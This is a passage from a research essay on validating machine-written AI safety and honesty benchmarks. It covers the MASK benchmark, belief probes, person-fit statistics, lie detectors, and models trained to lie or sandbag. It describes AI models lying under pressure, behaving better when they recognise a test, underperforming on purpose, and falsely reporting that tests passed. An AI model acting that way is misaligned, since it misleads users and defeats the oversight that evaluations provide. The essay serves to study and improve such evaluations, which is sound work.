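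Reading further down the list becomes less and less useful. The researchers plotted the share of the 88 known flaws found against the number of questions read. The curves for all three of their measures rose steeply at first, well above those for two simpler methods, but they wrote in a summary for Stanford AI Lab that performance "plateaus quickly". Questions with ordinary answer patterns fill the rest of the list, and the flawed ones among them are in no useful order.

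The flaws that remain can change rankings substantially when models score close together. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier reviewers revised the benchmark, and second afterward.

Truong and colleagues report no sensitivity for the other benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, the reviewer read 50 of 5,693 items, less than 1 per cent. The precision would be the same whether those 50 contained nearly all of the benchmark's flaws or only a small fraction. Also reading a random sample of items would have given an estimate of the total number of flaws.

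### Letting a language model read first

A language model can read every item cheaply, so Truong and colleagues also tried one as a first reader. They gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, each with its answer key and several graded replies. The model had to decide whether each question was valid, name the type of flaw if it wasn't, and give a reason in at most 15 words for a person to check.

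The 98 per cent precision reported for o1 in identifying invalid questions can't be precision in the usual sense. The set has about 30 invalid questions, so precision would be 100 per cent with no false alarms and at most about 97 per cent with one or more. The figure may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right.

The task was also narrow. Of the 30 or so invalid questions, 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The instructions described how the grader extracts the last number from a reply and included worked examples of the error it makes. If 98 of the 100 verdicts were right, o1 could have missed both the ambiguous question and the wrong key. The trial shows that a model can find a fault already described to it, but a new item pool will have faults that nobody has described yet.

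Language models did worse as general reviewers in *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, a small study by Kim, Khalil and Shin. One human expert and four OpenAI models used the same guidelines to rate 18 machine-written questions for 12- to 14-year-olds on a three-point scale. On each of several aspects, the expert gave two of the 18 items the lowest rating, which meant that an item was unfit for use. The models almost never gave that rating. One of them, o3-mini, gave the answer options of all 18 items the same score.

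The expert noticed faults that the models missed. Some items used jargon that weaker readers would misunderstand. In others, the answer appeared word for word in the passage, or the text presented a culturally contested idea as plainly good. Safety items can have the same faults, for instance if a sycophancy question reveals which reply would be flattering.

With only one human reviewer, Kim and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap comes from lenient models and how much from a strict expert. They also tried only one set of instructions, and all four models are old, so newer ones may be more critical. Still, the result is a good reason to compare a model reviewer with human reviewers before relying on it. Until then, a tester can use the model's complaints to decide which items to read first, but its approval isn't a substitute for reading them.

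### Machine-written exams taken by students

A much larger study, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), went further by using OpenAI's o3-mini both to write exam questions and to approve them. It produced a ten-question exam for each course from the course's syllabus and past assignments. A second call to the model classified each question as good or bad, and the program added some of these questions to the prompt as examples for the next round. Once there were 20 good questions, a final check removed any with a doubtful answer and kept the ten hardest.

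In all, 1,208 students in 71 American college classes took these exams. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, took exams made from expert-written questions for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardised test. Every student had taken the same preliminary test, which let the researchers put both groups on one scale with the 2PL.

The machine-written questions were easier. Students answered 60 per cent of them correctly, compared with 39 per cent of the AP questions. Average discrimination was 1.3 for the machine-written questions and 1.2 for the AP questions. The estimated difference was 0.09, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.25, so the two sets separated strong from weak students about equally well. Nobody assigned classes to exam types at random, and only statistics classes took the AP questions, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

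The study provides much less evidence about individual questions. None of the machine-written ones fell into the low-discrimination band, compared with 8 per cent of the AP questions, but this doesn't show that the program let no bad questions through. Most courses had their own exam, so each machine-written question had only about 17 respondents, while each AP question had roughly 200. With so few answers, the fitting method pulls every estimate strongly towards the average. It also allows only positive discriminations, so a question with a wrong answer key could not get a negative one.

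The results are good evidence that a language model can write questions that work well on average, at least in subjects where it can check the answers itself. Isley and colleagues judged quality from the students' answers and did not have experts review the questions, so the results don't show how many questions were wrong or off topic. Studies usually rely on expert review instead. A 2024 review of 60 papers on machine-written questions, which Isley and colleagues cite, found that most did not analyse any answers.

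### The case for answer patterns and the case for readers

Experts can't find some flaws by reading only the item and its key. The GSM8K grader marked "15.0" wrong when the key was "15", and "3 PM" wrong when the key was "15:00". It also marked a correct reply wrong if the last number in the reply repeated a detail from the question. The questions and keys are fine, so the fault appears only when models answer.

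Readers also miss flaws that are in the text, as presumably happened with the double meaning of "bird" in the AIR-Bench prompt described earlier. People looking for bad questions in GSM8K missed the 16 extra flaws, although some of these may be grading faults, which they were not looking for. Even a full expert review therefore leaves errors, and a tester who treats it as perfect will underrate the statistics.

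Truong and colleagues go too far when they conclude that benchmark quality "must be inferred from test-taker behavior". They acknowledge that their method doesn't address content validity and can miss cultural ambiguity.

A ThaiExam question shows what an expert reader adds to the statistics. A doctor is running to treat a badly injured patient when the national anthem begins, and everyone nearby is expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to keep running but take a route where nobody will see. The Thai reviewer thought it more ethical to take the quickest route, and explained that the exam board tends to reward outward conformity. The answer patterns had flagged the question but couldn't show that its key depends on a social norm. If the panel had consisted mostly of models that answer according to that norm, the question would have looked sound.

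Someone also has to read an item to judge its relevance. A model could pass the item about the Mumbai restaurant by adding a routine disclaimer that has nothing to do with stereotyping. If the graders of many other items rewarded the same disclaimer, all these items would correlate positively with one another, and the restaurant item would look like one of the better ones.

A model can also give a right answer for a wrong reason. The MMLU reviewers noticed that many models prefer "All of the above" when it is an option. That option is usually correct in most of the subjects they checked, so models do unusually well on hard questions. If the writing model never covered a topic, the response matrix has no column for it, so only someone who compares the items with the definition of the trait will notice that it is missing.

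How much expert reading the statistics can replace therefore depends on how the flaws are spread across the items. Machine-written pools tend to repeat the same mistakes, which makes their answer patterns less informative than those from a pool written by many people. But repeated mistakes also make it more useful for experts to read a small sample, because a mistake that appears in a tenth of the items is hard to miss.

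### A review plan for 10,000 items

A reasonable plan is to have the expert read the 300 flagged items and 300 items drawn at random from the other 9,700. At five minutes each, this takes 50 hours, compared with 833 for reading all 10,000. Reading the flagged items removes as many flaws as possible per hour, and reading the random items gives an estimate of how many flaws remain.

If the expert finds no flaws among the random items, the tester can work out the highest flaw rate that is still plausible. When a share $p$ of the items is flawed, the chance that 300 random ones are all sound is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

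$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

With no flaws found in the sample, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of the unflagged items, or up to 97 items, are flawed. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items read. One flaw in the sample would raise it to about 1.6 per cent, and three to about 2.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the expert notices every flaw in the items she reads. If she notices only 60 per cent of them, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.7 per cent. For a kind of flaw that she never notices, the sample sets no limit. The tester can estimate the expert's success rate by planting items with known flaws, such as a reversed key, a hint in an option or a question about the wrong trait. Planted flaws are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so the estimate will be somewhat too high. A second expert can read some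 of the same items as another check, though two people with the same training may overlook the same flaws.

Several details affect how well the plan works:

- The flagged items should come from more than one list, because different statistics find different flaws. The tester could take 200 with the lowest correlations within their own facet and 100 whose statistics change most when the writing model's family leaves the panel.
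- The expert shouldn't know which items are flagged. If she then finds flaws in 40 per cent of the flagged items and 2 per cent of the random ones, the ranking clearly works. If she finds 5 per cent in both, it doesn't, and she can read items in any order.
- Each item needs two or three of the models' replies and their scores beside it, or grading faults will stay hidden. Reading the replies could easily double the time to 100 hours, which is still less than an eighth of the full review.

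The limit applies to the pool as a whole and may be much too optimistic for part of it. If all 97 possible flaws were in one facet of 600 items, about a sixth of that facet would be flawed. Dividing the random sample equally among four facets gives 75 items each. If a facet's 75 items contain no flaws, the upper limit on its flaw rate is still about 4 per cent. A tester who wants to report separate scores for the facets needs a larger sample.

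Reading a random sample shows roughly how many flawed items remain in the pool, but it removes few of them. Suppose the expert finds six irrelevant items in her 300. The best estimate is that 2 per cent of the unflagged items, or 194, are irrelevant, and she has found only six of them. If the six share a template, the tester can find and remove every item that uses it. If they have nothing in common, the tester can improve the instructions and generate a new pool, pay for more reading, or accept the flaw rate and report it with the scores.

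Whether a 1 per cent flaw rate is acceptable depends on how people will use the test. Scattered flaws at that rate will rarely change a comparison between two models whose scores are far apart. They matter much more when a reported result depends on a single failure. If a developer intends to report that a model gave one dangerous answer in 10,000, someone has to read that item and the answer. Items that the whole panel passes also deserve a full reading when the subject is serious enough.

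### Which flaws each check can find

The table assumes a pool of 10,000 items, a varied panel and the 600 readings in the plan.

| Flaw | Response matrix | 300 random items |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong key on a single item | Usually, if the other keys are right | Only 3 per cent of such items |
| Wording that strong models read differently | Often | Only 3 per cent of such items |
| A grader that rejects some correct replies | Often, if it affects strong models more | If common, and if the expert sees the replies |
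| Reversed keys throughout a category | No, if the tester analyses the category alone | Almost certainly |
| Many items that measure something else | Rarely | Yes, if the expert looks for it |
| A missing facet | No | Yes, if the expert compares the sample with the definition |
| Ten irrelevant items with ordinary answers | No | About one time in four |
| A mistaken belief shared by the expert and the models | No | No |
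| Good behaviour only because the model detects a test | No | No |

The random sample is best at catching widespread flaws. If one of 16 equal categories had all its keys reversed, as happened to two categories in the model-written collection from 2022, the chance of drawing 300 items and getting none from that category would be less than one in 100 million. A faulty template used for 50 items would have a 78 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. The sample can also show what is missing from the pool. If none of the 300 items concerns a user who pushes back against a correct answer, such items almost certainly make up less than about 1 per cent of the pool.

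Both checks are likely to miss small groups of flawed items with ordinary answer patterns, and only more reading would find them. More reading doesn't help with the flaws in the last two rows. If experts and models share a false belief, the wrong key looks right to both. If a model has noticed that it is being tested, nothing unusual shows up in its replies or in the matrix. Finding these flaws requires evidence from outside the item, such as new medical research or a record of what the model does when it has no reason to suspect a test.

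A direct test of the plan would take one machine-written safety pool, screen it with a panel, have experts read every item, and count the flawed items the screening missed. Each study above covers only part of this. GSM8K has a partial list of known flaws, but its questions are about mathematics. AIR-Bench is a safety benchmark, but the reviewer read only the items that looked worst. The items in the BenchBench trial were machine-written, but they tested capability, and two people audited fewer than one in 100. These studies give good reason to expect that a panel will find isolated wrong keys and grading faults efficiently, but they don't show how many irrelevant or wrongly keyed safety items would remain after screening.

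Much of the data for such a test already exists. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* publicly releases the scored answers behind this work, covering 180 models and 21,905 items, including AIR-Bench. Reading all of AIR-Bench at five minutes an item would take about 474 hours. Reading 300 random items from it would take 25 hours and give the first estimate of how many flaws the review of the 50 most suspicious items missed.

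## Why honesty resists this kind of validation

Honesty means saying what one believes, while truthfulness means saying what is true. A doctor who sincerely recommends a useless treatment is honest but wrong. A salesman who invents a claim about a car is dishonest even if the claim happens to be correct. A tester can score truthfulness by comparing an answer with the facts, but to score honesty she has to compare it with what the model believes, which the response matrix doesn't record.

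### Two models with the same answers

Two models can answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and give false answers to the same 40 for different reasons. One is mistaken about those 40 facts and says what it believes, while the other knows all 100 facts and gives the false answers because the users want to hear them. Their rows in the response matrix are identical. An IRT program works only from the matrix, so it must give both models the same trait level, and a factor model must give them the same score on every factor. Adding more models to the panel couldn't separate the two.

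Let $k$ be the share of items on which a model's belief is true, and $\ell$ the chance that the model contradicts its belief. The chance of a false statement is then

$$P(\text{false}) = k\,\ell + (1-k)(1-\ell)$$

The first term covers true beliefs that the model contradicts. The second covers false beliefs that it reports honestly, because contradicting a false belief on a yes-or-no question produces a true statement. The mistaken model has $k = 0.6$ and $\ell = 0$, and the lying model has $k = 1$ and $\ell = 0.4$. A third model with $k = 0.8$ and $\ell = 1/3$ would also make false statements 40 per cent of the time, so the observed rate alone can't determine both $k$ and $\ell$.

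Real rows would rarely match exactly. An ignorant model fails mostly on obscure facts, and a dishonest one mostly where the pressure to please is strong. MIRT could help tell them apart if the pool varied obscurity and pressure independently. Using only facts that nearly every model knows also helps. If $k$ is 0.98, a false-answer rate of 40 per cent means the model contradicts its beliefs 39.6 per cent of the time. But this test covers only well-known facts, which models may lie about less often. A more general solution is to ask about each fact twice, once with pressure to lie and once without.

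### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. The procedure has three steps:

1. A belief probe asks about the fact neutrally. An example from Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page that ranks models on this test, is whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The tester asks this three times and then asks two related questions. If all the answers agree, the model counts as holding a belief.
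2. A separate conversation gives the model a reason to claim the opposite. For instance, it may have to speak for a client whose reputation the truth would damage.
3. A judge works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, and one that matches it is honest even if it is false. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate accuracy score.

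In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt states the relevant fact, so there is no probe. On the 100 questions above, MASK would record no lies and 60 per cent accuracy for the mistaken model, and 40 lies and 100 per cent accuracy for the other.

Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The automatic labels agreed with manual ones on 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier replies. Its answers matched the labels 83.6 per cent of the time, a much closer match than Contreras's study found between general self-descriptions and behaviour.

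The fall in honesty depends partly on the scoring. MASK's honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evading the question or having no stable belief also raises a model's score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate in the full results, at 13.1 per cent. It was honest on 13.9 per cent of examples and evasive or without a belief on the other 73 per cent. When it had a belief and took a position, it lied 49 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on twice as many examples overall, but on a smaller share, 36 per cent, of the examples where it had a belief and took a position.

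Calculated this way, the lie rate still rises from 49 per cent for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 68 per cent for the largest. But the negative correlation between computation and honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded examples without a belief, and disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied at least once in ten attempts. The results are good evidence that scale doesn't make models more honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

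By October 2026, honesty scores on the leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, ranged from about 96 to 42 per cent. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that 25 to 35 per cent of responses are evasive or lack a belief. The prompts were also developed against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could make those models and their relatives look less honest than models that weren't used to choose the prompts.

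Developers have used the score in release decisions. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI's criterion for misalignment risk was a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK. A later version adds that xAI soon released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch's main objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A simpler flaw is that a model can meet the threshold because it has very little knowledge.

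### Disputes over what the model believed

MASK assumes that a model's belief in the neutral conversation carries over to the pressured one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give reasons to doubt this. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen is not a lie. Ren and colleagues try to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that offer supposed new evidence for the falsehood.

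The model might also treat the conversation as fiction. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a narrated scene, describing the agent's posture and steady voice before he gives a false assurance. MASK would label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues compare it to an actor's lines. When told to stop role-playing after MASK conversations, Gemini nearly always identified itself correctly, which suggests that it had not taken the role as real.

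The belief probes aren't always neutral either. *MASK*, a guide to the test on a British government site, includes an example about a man who committed electoral fraud. One probe is a direct question about whether he did it, but another is a leading question suggesting that the accusations are clearly just political attacks. A model that says yes to both is inconsistent and counts as having no belief, so its later denial can't count as a lie. A sycophantic model could therefore improve its honesty score by agreeing with leading questions.

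People can disagree about what counts as a lie even when they agree on what the model believes. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector called Jev on the replies of a small Gemma model. In one task, the model continued a user's draft that contained a false claim about George Washington Carver and peanut butter. Jev counted this as the model asserting the claim, but the reference judge ruled that the model had not committed to it. Of Jev's 13 false alarms on such tasks, 11 were disagreements of this kind.

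Jev also did worse when it followed a rebuilt version of MASK's scoring steps than when it answered one general question about each reply. On well-known facts, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.78 with the steps and 0.98 with the single question. Abstentions and small errors accumulated from step to step. Both figures measure agreement with a reference judge, not how often Jev was right about the model's actual belief.

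MASK also doesn't count omissions as lies. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, its makers say they record these as evasion. A model that hides a product's defect can therefore get the same score as one that openly declines to comment.

### How missing beliefs distort the statistics

Counting "no belief" as honest can make a test look reliable even when the models are equally honest. For example, every model on a panel might lie with a 40 per cent chance whenever it holds a belief. Half of the models hold stable beliefs on 40 per cent of the items, and the other half on 90 per cent. The less knowledgeable models will be scored as honest on 84 per cent of items and the more knowledgeable ones on 64 per cent. Any two items will correlate at about 0.05, which is enough to give a 100-item test a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85, although the test is ranking the models by how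 little they know.

Leaving those cells blank is better, but each model then has its own set of items. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a strict version of this approach. It treats the answer a model gives consistently in five neutral attempts as the model's default belief, and drops every question the model gets wrong. This makes sense for testing whether detectors can recover knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role, as the paper does, but it would be riskier for comparing the honesty of different models.

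For example, a test might have 50 items about easy facts and 50 about obscure ones. Two equally honest models take it, and the stronger one knows everything the weaker one knows. Of the items whose answers it knows, each model lies on 20 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the obscure ones.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy facts known | 45 | 50 |
| Obscure facts known | 5 | 40 |
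| Expected lies | 11.5 | 30 |
| Lie rate on all 100 items | 11.5% | 30% |
| Lie rate on facts the model knows | 23% | 33% |
| Lie rate on facts both models know | 23% | 23% |

Comparing the models only on facts that both know removes the difference. But in a large panel, there may be few facts that every model knows. IRT can place models that answered different items on one scale by accounting for each item's difficulty. However, the usual methods assume that a missing answer gives no further information about the trait. That assumption fails if knowledgeable models tend to be more or less honest than others. The tester could instead use a single statistical model that fits knowledge to the probe answers and honesty to the pressured statements, and lets the two traits correlate.

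Blank cells also reduce the number of models available for each correlation. If 60 per cent of 80 models know each of two facts, and knowing one is unrelated to knowing the other, only about 29 models know both and can contribute to the correlation between the items. With 29 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.60. Models that know one obscure fact tend to know others, so in practice more would know both. But these would be mostly strong models, and the tester would learn little about how the items work for the rest.

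### Dishonesty that the whole panel shares

If every assistant tells users that it has double-checked its answer when it hasn't, an item about this produces a column of zeros, and most IRT analyses drop it. A smaller shared bias stays in the data but disappears into the item difficulties. If a common training practice lowers every model's honesty by $\delta$, the 2PL gives

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-\delta-b_j)\big)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-(b_j+\delta))\big)$$

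The program can't distinguish a drop in the models' honesty from a rise in the items' difficulty. Testers usually set the average trait level to 0, so the program attributes the whole change to item difficulty. A trait level of 0 means average honesty for that panel, which could be very poor.

Developers train their models on similar text and often reward similar kinds of reply, so the models could plausibly share a bias. The model that writes the test items may have it too. That model might never write an item about false claims of double-checking, or it might mark the reassuring reply as the honest one.

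MASK can more easily find a bias that all the models share because it compares each statement with a belief. If every model lied on 40 per cent of examples, that rate would be obvious even though it didn't distinguish between the models. But this works only if the bias doesn't also affect the answers MASK uses to establish beliefs. If developers trained all their models to deny some ability, the models would probably deny it in the neutral conversation too, and MASK would record the denial as an honest belief. Adding a research model without that training could reveal the bias, but someone would first have to suspect it.

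### Behaviour that changes in a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various MASK prompts in real deployment, and included prompts that real developers had written for comparison. All the models except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones, and the newer and larger models were generally the most sceptical.

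The question may have drawn attention to the artificial details, so Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading one: what job would the person sending each prompt most likely have? It very often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This shows that the model can recognise the tests when asked who would send them, but not that it does so while answering them.

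Recognising a test could change a model's score a lot. Suppose two models both lie to real users 40 per cent of the time in some situation, but only 5 per cent of the time when they recognise a test. If one recognises 30 per cent of the items and the other 90 per cent, their measured lie rates will be 29.5 and 8.5 per cent. The second will look far more honest, though both lie to real users equally often. Recognition could also make a model look less honest, because a model that recognises the scenario with the President as invented may respond with fiction.

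Machine-written items may be especially easy to recognise as tests. Ren and colleagues had people write MASK's pressure prompts because early attempts to generate them gave poor quality and little variety, and because machine-written prompts use stock names such as "ABC Company" that make a scenario look like a test. Language models did write most of MASK's propositions and belief probes. The Google models still judged most of the human-written pressure prompts implausible.

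### Looking for inconsistent patterns

Some changes of behaviour leave traces in a model's row. *Person-fit* statistics measure how unlikely a model's pattern of answers is, given its trait level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one called $l_z$:

$$l_z=\frac{\sum_j\big[x_j\ln P_j+(1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big]-E}{SD}$$

The sum is the log-probability of the observed answers. $E$ and $SD$ are its expected average and standard deviation for a model at that trait level. Suppose a model has a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of passing three items. Its $l_z$ is 0.5 if it passes only the easiest item and −4.2 if it passes only the hardest, although the number of passes is the same.

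The researchers tested this on HarmBench's direct requests, using the instruction to be cautious described earlier. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to the model's weakest category or to items with a certain trigger. The cut-off for $l_z$ wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models.

| Where behaviour changed | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% (28 of 31) |
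| Triggered items only | 97% (29 of 30) |
| Every item | 35% (11 of 31) |

Selective changes break the usual relation between easy and hard items. A uniform change mostly makes the model look like a more cautious one, which isn't suspicious in itself. To catch uniform changes, the researchers compared the model's trait level on 40 items with an earlier estimate and flagged 84 per cent of those runs. With both checks, they detected 94 to 97 per cent of runs of each kind.

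The earlier estimate helps only if the model was behaving normally at the time. A model that has recognised every test since its release will have a consistent history of good behaviour, and the comparison will show no change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that followed instructions, and they warn that these may be easier to catch than models trained to avoid detection. Because the items measured refusal, the results don't show how well the method would work on honesty items with many blank cells.

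The person-fit check also produces false alarms. If five models in 100 changed their behaviour selectively, it would flag nearly all five, along with nine or ten ordinary models. That is good enough for choosing which models to investigate, but not for accusing a developer.

### Models trained to be dishonest

The panel can't show what an honest score looks like, so a tester may want to add models known to be dishonest. The tester gives the item pool to a model before and after training it to lie. A good pool should give the model a clearly lower honesty score after the training, but it should not lower the score of a model that has only lost some knowledge.

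*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this kind. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on either correct or incorrect material, then tested them on parts of MASK. When the prompt supplied the facts, the copy trained on incorrect mathematics scored 34.3 for honesty, and the copy trained on correct mathematics scored 56.9. For medical material, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the prompt contained the relevant facts. But on requests to write disinformation, the copy trained on incorrect mathematics changed in the opposite direction. Either that training didn't make the model generally less honest, or it did and this part of MASK failed to detect the change.

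A model trained to say false things may come to believe them, or may repeat them by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models built to lie or hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. For example, a model trained to secretly believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23 per cent of the new situations tested.

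Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and checked the models' beliefs in two ways. They removed training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they tested whether some of the models used the belief elsewhere. One model denied knowing the user's gender when asked, but chose feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French. The models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60 or 78 per cent of new situations, depending on the base model. The translation task tests for the belief without asking about it, so it is harder for a model to evade.

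These cases are much better known, but the models' secrets are narrow. A model that lies only about the user's gender might be honest about antibiotics, so a good pool of honesty items could miss the lying unless some items covered the user's gender. All 13 models also come from two closely related versions of Qwen. Dishonesty that arises by accident during ordinary training might look quite different.

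### Measuring belief inside the model

Another option is to look for signs of belief in a model's internal activity. Cooney and colleagues tested two programs that do this, and a third that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to unrelated questions. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. Median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 when models were instructed to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to hide something.

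A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 isn't much use for scoring individual items. If it is right 65 per cent of the time on both lies and honest answers, a model that lies on 20 per cent of items will appear to lie on 41 per cent, and one that lies on 40 per cent will appear to lie on 47 per cent. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to six, and with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 it would disappear.

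Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. One of the internal detectors scored only 0.52 but still rated a random lie above a random honest answer 75 per cent of the time, so its cut-off was probably in the wrong place. Across 31 models, all the detectors were also better at detecting instructed lying in more capable models. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams tried to build a better lie detector.

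A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this method an advantage. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who base labels on written reasoning count any unwritten deception as honest. All such work is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To check a belief detector, researchers need cases in which they already know the belief, and establishing it is itself a form of lie detection.

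### Comparing tests with ordinary use

Records of real use avoid part of this problem. If a log shows that a coding assistant saw two tests fail just before telling the user that all of them had passed, it is unlikely that the assistant didn't know. It also had less reason to suspect a safety test. A developer could check whether models that do well on the honesty pool make fewer false claims of this kind. This comparison could even reveal a bias that all the models share, because the log is a standard independent of the panel.

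Checking claims against logs works only when the logs contain the relevant evidence, so it cannot detect insincere praise of a poem. Serious lies may also be rare. Finding no false claims in 3,000 independent, representative records would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one in 1,000 records contains a false claim. Models now do much of their work in long automated tasks, which closely resemble some tests, so even these records may include behaviour meant for an evaluator. Outside researchers also seldom have access to the records, partly for good privacy reasons.

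### Why experts can't settle it by reading

MASK received far more expert attention than most machine-written item pools will. Trained contributors wrote the pressure prompts, auditors checked a random 10% of the completed work, and the lead researchers reviewed nearly every example. The problems with role-play and test recognition remained because they depend on how each model interprets the example.

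Whether the antibiotics question tests honesty or medical knowledge also depends on the model that answers it. An expert who approves an item hasn't established what it tests for any particular model, and 10,000 items and 80 models make 800,000 combinations. She can also read a model's replies to the belief probe, but a consistent lie may look the same as a sincere mistake.

Her reading still improves the test. She can remove leading belief probes, decide whether continuing a false draft counts as a lie, and reject roles that invite fiction. She can also tell whether a fact is common enough for nearly all models to have learned it, although the probe answers will usually show this with less work.

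### Which other traits share the difficulty

Refusal is easier to validate than honesty because the reply contains most of what the tester wants to score. If a model gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent, an expert can tell from the reply that it failed to refuse, whatever it believed about the user or the chemistry. Refusal tests still suffer from test recognition and shared bias, and a model that says it doesn't know how to make the agent may be refusing, lying or telling the truth. But for many safety purposes, whether the model gives harmful help matters more than its reasons.

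| Trait | What the reply shows | What the tester also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Whether the model gave harmful help | Usually little, apart from how it behaves outside tests |
| Sycophancy | Whether it agreed with the user | What it says when the user gives no hint |
| Honesty | What it claimed | What it believed at that moment |
| Sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) | A wrong answer | Whether it could have given the right one |

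Sycophancy is harder to validate than refusal but easier than honesty. If a model praises a poem more when the user wrote it, comparing its two replies is enough to show that authorship changed the answer. The tester doesn't have to decide which verdict the model believed.

Sandbagging has the same identification problem as honesty. Two models may fail the same 40 of 100 mathematics problems, one because it can't solve them and the other on purpose. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do badly on mathematics in English but not in other languages. Asking the same questions in French would expose these models, but a tester who asked only in English couldn't distinguish them by score from models that are weak at mathematics.
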